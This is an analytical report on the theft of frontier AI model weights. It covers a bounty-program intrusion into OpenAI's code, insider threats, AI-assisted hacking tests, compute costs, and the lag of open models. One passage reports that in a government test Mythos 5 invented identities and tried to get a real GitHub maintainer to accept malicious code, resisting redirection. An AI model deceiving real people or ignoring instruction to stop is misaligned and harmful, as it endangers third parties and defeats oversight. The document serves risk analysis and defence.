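On 25 July three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's main code repository. They were working under an OpenAI scheme that pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. They started at OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on another company's software, and from there got into employees' accounts. The attack took less than three days, including a few hours of the researchers' own time, and under $3,000 in fees for AI models, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI paid them $6,500.

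This is the closest public estimate of the price of breaking into a frontier developer, but it covers only getting to the code. OpenAI told Reuters that this store doesn't contain the weights or all of its code, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate places with strict access controls (The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*). The researchers stopped once they had proved they could get in, so they didn't find out how much harder it would have been to reach the weights.

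OpenAI fixed the flaws within 14 hours of their report, as Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* notes. That is quick for a software fix but slow compared with copying a file. If an intruder had reached the weights, a one-gigabit line could have carried

50,400 seconds × 10⁹ bits per second ÷ 8 = 6.3 × 10¹² bytes

in 14 hours, or six copies of a one-terabyte model. A fast response protects weights only if something else, such as a cap on outgoing data, has already slowed the thief down.

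OpenAI had an earlier breach in 2023, when an outsider took details about GPT-4. The company said the intruder had reached only the Slack channels that all its staff could read, but a lot of research was on Slack at the time. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that employees had warned its leaders for years about how widely such information circulated. Three said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the environments where it tests new models. OpenAI says it now does, and one source said it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

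The size and complexity of OpenAI's code may once have put off some attackers. AI agents can now read through that much code, so a thief who gets in can more easily find what matters. The weights never had this protection, because a terabyte file is easy to recognise.

Anthropic's record is harder to judge. In late October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into the company and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of its models. Anthropic said the data consisted of some business contacts and basic user account records. Neither company mentioned weights. Cathedral, which sells security, has an interest in making the breach sound serious, and Anthropic has an interest in playing it down.

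Insiders are a more direct threat. On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. He has not been convicted, and the charge isn't about weights. But if it is true, someone with a staff badge and a tool for searching internal documents was working against the company, and measures against hackers would not have kept him out.

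Outside companies played a part in most of these cases. The Fireworks intruders came in through a cloud provider, and the Hacktron researchers through forum software. The forum users who got access to Mythos Preview had help from someone at a contractor. OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw in a third party's software. A developer can train its own staff and secure its own facilities, but it has much less control over its suppliers. This supports RAND's advice that the highest security levels require a small number of trusted suppliers.

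### Which attackers the developers expect to stop

The developers have been fairly open about the limits of their protection. Anthropic's standard for its third safety tier doesn't cover sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind recommends nothing above RAND's security level 4, which isn't meant to withstand a leading state's top-priority operations.

Anthropic's prospectus names states, state-sponsored groups and company insiders as threats to its data and models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risks include people taking jobs at the company under false identities and outsiders pressuring employees to hand over information. Lawyers write risk sections to cover anything that might go wrong, so the list shows which attackers Anthropic worries about but is not a forecast that they will succeed.

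Anthropic's decision to delay training is more telling. Its prospectus says it put off pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft (reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed this before its 30 November announcement that it was moving pre-training to January, and both may concern the same model. A company about to sell its shares had little reason to delay its next product unless it thought its existing defences were inadequate for that product.

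OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, but didn't claim that it could stop all of them. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, thinks competition prevents that level of protection. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against America's greatest adversaries. Two of the leading companies have since held back training for a few weeks at a time, partly over security, so he was too pessimistic, at least about short delays.

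Outside experts don't expect the gap to close soon. The SL5 Task Force predicts that, on the present course, AI systems will automate AI research before level 5 security arrives. This is an informed judgement by people who want companies to build such protection, not a measured forecast. RAND's 2024 scores are also expert opinion. In those scores, eight attack routes are open only to states, which fits the present record of many criminal break-ins and no visible thefts of frontier weights. The record would also look like this if nobody had tried very hard to steal them.

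### Why silence is weak evidence

When Alper reported on Khanna's letters at the start of October, few thefts of weights were known. How much comfort to take from this depends on whether the public would have heard about a theft. Suppose that, before considering the news, someone thinks there is a probability p that a particular kind of thief has taken a developer's weights. Let q be the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. If there has been no news, the probability falls to

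p × (1 − q) ÷ [p × (1 − q) + (1 − p)].

Take p = 20% as an invented starting point. A gang that wanted to sell or post the file would probably give itself away, so let q be 90%. The probability then drops to

0.02 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 2.4%.

An intelligence service would hide its copy. If q is only 10% for a spy agency, the result is

0.18 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 18%,

hardly lower than before. The silence is good evidence that no gang has been selling a leading closed model around the world. It tells us almost nothing about spies.

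Even the break-ins that became public took a while to come to light. The Hacktron researchers announced theirs 55 days after it happened. Fireworks took a month to find out that its intruders had reached customers' models. Hugging Face published its first account without knowing whose AI had attacked it, and OpenAI took ten days to tell the company, according to *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026). In each case somebody noticed the intrusion or admitted to it, but a state could secretly copy a file without either happening.

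Developers also have reasons to keep a theft quiet. Disclosing it would embarrass them and alarm their customers, and California's law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. A listed company risks lawsuits from investors if it hides something so important, so Anthropic has had an added reason since November to disclose any theft it notices.

Some evidence, however, makes it less likely that frontier weights have reached China's commercial laboratories. Chinese companies went on distilling Claude in 2026, and a company that already had Claude's weights would have had much less need to. American officials who wanted stricter rules accused those companies of distillation and smuggling, but the letters and advisories they published describe no theft of a frontier model's weights. An intelligence service could still hold a copy that it shares with nobody, or American officials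 could know about a theft and keep it classified.

### AI tools for attack and defence

AI is quickly making break-ins easier. Digital Trends' *Security researchers used Claude to hack into OpenAI* recounts how Hacktron's researchers found a flaw, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 failed to turn it into a working attack. Opus 5 succeeded the day after Anthropic released it. Hacktron concluded that the complexity of software no longer protects companies once a model can turn flaws into working attacks.

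Those two attempts are one example from one team, and people still chose the target and carried out most of the attack by hand. Digital Trends reports that the researchers had ordinary subscriptions, but Tom's Hardware says they used a version of Claude with some restrictions relaxed for approved security researchers. A criminal would normally have to use the stricter version or a less capable open model. A stolen frontier model would have no such restrictions, so the first theft could make later ones easier.

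Government testers also measure hacking ability directly. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. When its first efforts failed, the model invented identities and tried to persuade a real person who maintained a GitHub project to accept malicious code. Anthropic disclosed this on 23 October, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), and said the model was very hard to steer away from the attack, even after the company told it that it was dealing with real people. The behaviour suggests that AI could help thieves manipulate people as well as break into systems. It also shows that a good score in a simulation can come from methods the testers didn't intend.

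Simulated tests leave out much of what protects weights. Testers usually build a target that somebody can solve, while a developer's real network may have no usable flaw on the day of the attack. In a test the model can fail and start again, but a real failure may set off an alarm. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its runs. Over 20 independent runs, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

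Now suppose that each failed attempt on a real company has a 30% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The chance of getting in before that happens is

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 27%.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI model succeeds in 10% of its attempts to break in and can keep trying until it is caught. If alarms catch only 5% of its failed attempts, its chance of eventually succeeding is 69%. A success rate from a test therefore can't be read as the chance of a theft. The company's monitoring can matter as much as the model's skill, and a test without defenders doesn't measure that monitoring. A thief also has to get a very large file out after breaking in, which tests of finding one piece of data don't cover. These tests also show little about bribery or physical access, which a state might use.

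In May and June, AI agents made what researchers at the lab Transluce called "apparently failed rudimentary hacking attempts" on a Canadian government website. The researchers thought the pattern matched OpenAI's agents but couldn't confirm the link.

Defenders have the same tools and can use them on their own systems first. Hugging Face noticed its intruders because an AI system sorted its security alerts, and AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Anthropic's count of more than 18,000 security issues fixed doesn't show how many remain, and an attacker needs only a few that can be combined. Still, the Hacktron researchers got in through forum software with an outdated component, which a routine check could have found without AI.

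Better hacking tools will help a thief less than they helped Hacktron if a developer keeps the machines that hold its weights separate from its forums, chat channels and contractors. Each outside data centre that serves the model makes that separation harder to maintain, because the developer's suppliers then have to be as careful as the developer.

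## What a stolen copy is worth to its holder

The value of a stolen model depends on what its holder can do with it that he couldn't do with the best alternative. Anyone who wants a powerful model can more easily download an open-weight one for free, pay for a closed one, or buy a stolen API key, and a company can distil a rival's model through its service. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, similarly uses the term "marginal risk" for the danger a model adds beyond what is already available.

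### What a thief might use it for

| Use | Chips needed | Closest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into chosen networks | One server or a few | Open models, stolen API keys |
| Weapons research | One server | Open models, hired experts |
| Finding the model's weaknesses | One server or a few | Questioning the official service |
| Speeding up the thief's own AI development | Hundreds or thousands of chips | The thief's own models, distillation |
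| Selling access | Hundreds of chips or more | Reselling stolen API keys |
| Selling the file | Almost none | None |

The first three uses don't require running many copies of the model, because a single result can be enough, such as one unknown software flaw or one input that makes the official model fail. AI development does, because the weights reveal the model's structure but little about the data and methods used to build it, so a rival would gain mainly by using copies as programmers and research assistants. Several thousand such assistants might matter to a laboratory with hundreds of staff, but one would add little.

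Reselling a stolen model looks like a poor business. Jet Night's customers pay $60 a month for models that run on computing someone else pays for, whereas a gang selling access to a stolen copy would have to pay for its own chips. Selling the file avoids that cost, but every buyer can copy and resell it, so the first sale would probably be the only lucrative one.

A stolen copy is both up to date and private, and no alternative offers both. Developers of closed models can monitor how customers use them, while open models run privately but trail the leading models. The first large hacking campaign run mostly by AI shows why someone might want both advantages. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations in 2025, leaving an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work to the AI. The group got into a few of them.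 Anthropic detected the campaign that September because the group was using its service. The hackers could have run an open model on their own machines, so their choice of a monitored American service suggests they thought the better model was worth the risk.

### The chips for one copy

Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their size, so Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best public stand-in. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored at half a byte each:

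2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes

1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 9.9,

or ten chips. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks, called experts, for each token. This saves arithmetic but not memory, because the chips have to hold all of them.

Ten chips is a minimum. Some layers use two bytes per parameter, and the chips also need working memory for each conversation. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a widely used open-source program for running models, says that the model barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and needs at least 16 of the B200s that came before them. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, by a semiconductor research firm, puts the retail rental price of a B300 at $3 an hour. One server would therefore cost

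8 chips × $3 × 24 hours = $576 a day,

or about $17,000 a month, which a successful ransomware gang could afford. On eight chips of a closely related type, the GB300, vLLM got 111 tokens a second for a single user, several times faster than most people read.

Older chips can hold a stolen model's weights but run the model slowly. In SemiAnalysis' comparison *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, each GB300 processed about 11,800 tokens a second and each H200 about 70. The H200s could serve roughly one agent at a time. The H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that Washington had approved for China.

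Most of that difference may come from software. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* explains that nobody has written the specially tuned code that the H200's generation of chips needs for this model. The same generation ran DeepSeek's R1 well for years because engineers kept working on the code. A state with a stock of older chips could assign a team to write the code for this model, but a gang would have trouble hiring one.

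### What thousands of agents would need

Published speeds for Kimi K3 can make a large operation look far cheaper than it is. SemiAnalysis measured 6,083 tokens a second per B300 chip when each user received 50 tokens a second, which suggests that one chip can serve about 120 users. But the 6,083 tokens include text the model reads as well as text it writes, and an agent rereads its instructions and earlier work at every step. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes tests in which more than 95% of the input came from a cache of text the system had already processed.

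Counts of simultaneous agents are a better guide. vLLM's *Kimi K3* lists a setup in which 40 GB300 chips handled 336 clients, each replaying a recorded session of a coding agent. Another used 56 chips for 240 clients. For 5,000 agents, these ratios give

5,000 × 40 ÷ 336 ≈ 595 chips

and

5,000 × 56 ÷ 240 ≈ 1,167 chips.

At $3 an hour per chip, that is $43,000 to $84,000 a day, or roughly $16 million to $31 million a year. The estimate is rough because a replayed session includes pauses while the agent waits for its tools, and some sessions start several sub-agents at once. Ord's argument about inference implies that the cost would also be higher for a model that reasons longer before answering.

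The law can be an obstacle as well as money. A Chinese company that rented 595 GB300s abroad would almost certainly exceed the November rule's limit on remote access, which is roughly 750 much weaker chips. A single rented server would be far below the limit.

### How far free models trail

The best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index of ability. The gap was 8 points on that index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

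How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier varies with the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking ability as of October, when Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the leading open model, and about seven months on a test of reading photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

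AISI compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the longer attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI places less weight on the longer attacks because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it didn't tune its setup to maximize their performance.

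Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models more generally. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. That would make Epoch's four-month gap nearly eight months. But private testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, which can serve degraded versions, so the private figure may be too high.

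A lag in months also doesn't show how much ability a thief would gain. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best closed model in the comparison, scored 60. AISI warns that its estimate can't predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps in hacking ability that it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. A thief who stole a model just after such a jump would gain more ability than the average lag suggests.

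In biology, free models may already have been close a year earlier. Zhang cites OpenAI's August 2025 test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, in which its open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. By that measure, a thief would have gained very little from stealing the closed model. But the test couldn't show much difference between models near the top, and it didn't involve any laboratory work. In February 2026 Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on hacking tasks, but AISI warns against inferring anything about other abilities from its hacking results, so GLM-5.2 may not help such a programme as much.

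### The joint test of Kimi K3

The most direct evidence of what a hacker would gain from stealing a model comes from a joint assessment of Kimi K3 by Britain's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published on 23 July 2026 and updated in August. They gave the model two main tests.

The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and gets partial credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the program. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets attackers run any code they like on the target. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Like Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 never achieved it, according to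 The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

In the second test, the models attacked a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

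CAISI called the results preliminary. It estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that figure is less certain than those for other models. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the attacker. The testers also built in a route to the end and gave the models initial access. A real company might stop Kimi K3 much earlier, and might stop the closed models too.

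The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the results overstate what ordinary customers could do with those models. A stolen copy would also run without those safeguards, so the results are a fairly good comparison between a stolen copy and a free download.

Free models have improved since July. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because a published fix shows where the flaw is. A stolen frontier model probably offers the greatest advantage on flaws that nobody has reported yet and on the hardest targets.

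### How quickly a copy dates

A stolen copy loses its advantage over free models when someone publishes an equal one:

length of advantage = date of an equal open model − date the stolen copy starts running.

The thief in the staged-release example copied the weights 10 days after launch and needed 20 more to get them running. If open models take four months, or about 120 days, to catch up, he has

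120 − 30 = 90 days.

With a seven-month lag, as in some of the hacking estimates, the thief has about 180 days. Someone who copied the same weights five months after launch would gain nothing with a four-month lag and about 40 days with a seven-month lag. Stealing a model before its release is worth more. If the thief took it 60 days before launch and again needed 20 days, he would have 160 days even with the four-month lag.

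GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index when OpenAI released it in August 2025. By April 2026, anyone could download Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. A thief who copied GPT-5 at launch would have had the best model, and a little over eight months later a free download could match it. That is twice Epoch's average lag, but each score is uncertain by several points, so one pair of models is only a rough check.

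Chips also become less important over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. By then, a hobbyist could get the same performance at home, while the thief would still be renting a server to run the stolen model.

For some purposes, a stolen model needs to stay ahead of free ones for only a few months. A company that wants a good assistant will want a better one next year, but an attacker may need the model only once. Suppose an intelligence service has a 90-day lead and uses it to look for unknown flaws in hospital software. Each flaw stays useful until someone else finds it and the hospitals install the fix, which could be long after a free model has caught up. Instructions for making a pathogen don't go out of date either. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,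 it didn’t*, one critic of releasing dangerous abilities points out that a hospital, unlike a ransomware crew, can't change its tactics within a week.

AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time" for defenders, which is much the same idea as Toner's adaptation buffer.

### What doesn't come with the file

A leading model needs a lot of software around it to run well, as vLLM's work on Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot explained the model's design to vLLM's engineers before the release and helped them plan how to store and reuse text the model had already processed. Nvidia wrote some of the code that runs on its chips. Inferact trained a small helper model that guesses the next few tokens for Kimi K3 to check. On eight chips, the helper raised the speed for a single user from 111 tokens a second to 331. Someone who steals a closed model can't ask its developer for help, and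 any supplier they ask might report them.

A thief may not know how to format requests to a stolen model. Kimi K3, for example, is built to take requests that a program assembles with exact markers separating the system's instructions, the user's question and any tool results. It puts its reasoning, its answer and its tool requests in separate sections. Getting these details wrong may make the model work badly, especially as an agent. The thief could work them out by trial and error, but that would use up part of the lead gained by the theft.

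A thief who steals the developer's code along with the weights avoids much of the engineering needed to use them. Storing the two separately forces him to break in twice or do that engineering himself. The Hacktron researchers, for example, reached OpenAI's main code repository, but it didn't hold the weights.

The holder of a stolen copy would not get the developer's later updates. To train a successor, they would need data, chips and experience that the developer has and they may lack.

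### What a criminal group gains

Most gangs would gain little from a stolen copy. It wouldn't save them much money, because a server to run it costs $576 a day whether or not anyone uses it. A full attempt at the simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Free models are also good enough for much of the work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

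Gangs usually don't need the best hacker available. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-assisted campaigns so far have relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Kimi K3 can already exploit a small, badly defended network if someone gives it a way in. A stolen frontier model would help most in attacking well-defended companies or finding unknown flaws to sell to brokers like Operation Zero.

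A group that wants to kill people is a different case, because it needs to succeed only once and doesn't care about profit. Zhang sorts attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model could make up for some missing skill and knowledge, but a small group would still need the other four. A stolen frontier model without refusals might help such a group more than a free model would, particularly in biology, but the public tests are too crude to show how much more.

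If someone else steals the weights and posts them, all these groups would have a current model as their free alternative and would pay only for the chips to run it.

### What a state gains

An intelligence service gains more, because it has the other four attributes and attacks the hardest targets. The gap between Kimi K3's zero out of 41 and an average of 20 matters a great deal to an agency trying to break into a foreign ministry. The agency needs only a few servers and has engineers who can write the missing software. It could also study the copy to prepare attacks on opponents who rely on the same model.

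Speeding up AI development is a realistic motive for far fewer states. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China hold about 90% of the world's computing power for frontier AI, so hardly any other country could run thousands of agents on a leading model without taking computing power from other uses. For those countries, a stolen copy would mainly be a tool for espionage or weapons research. Even those with no frontier developer of their own can download open models, so they would gain only the few months by which open models trail the leading ones.

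China has the laboratories and many of the chips, so it is the state most likely to benefit from using a stolen copy at scale. But chips running the stolen model can't train or run Chinese models at the same time, and export controls make that choice harder. Distillation already gives Chinese companies part of the benefit at lower risk. China would have the strongest reason to steal weights for its own AI work if an unreleased model were much better at research than anything its laboratories have, since they can't distil a model that hasn't been released.
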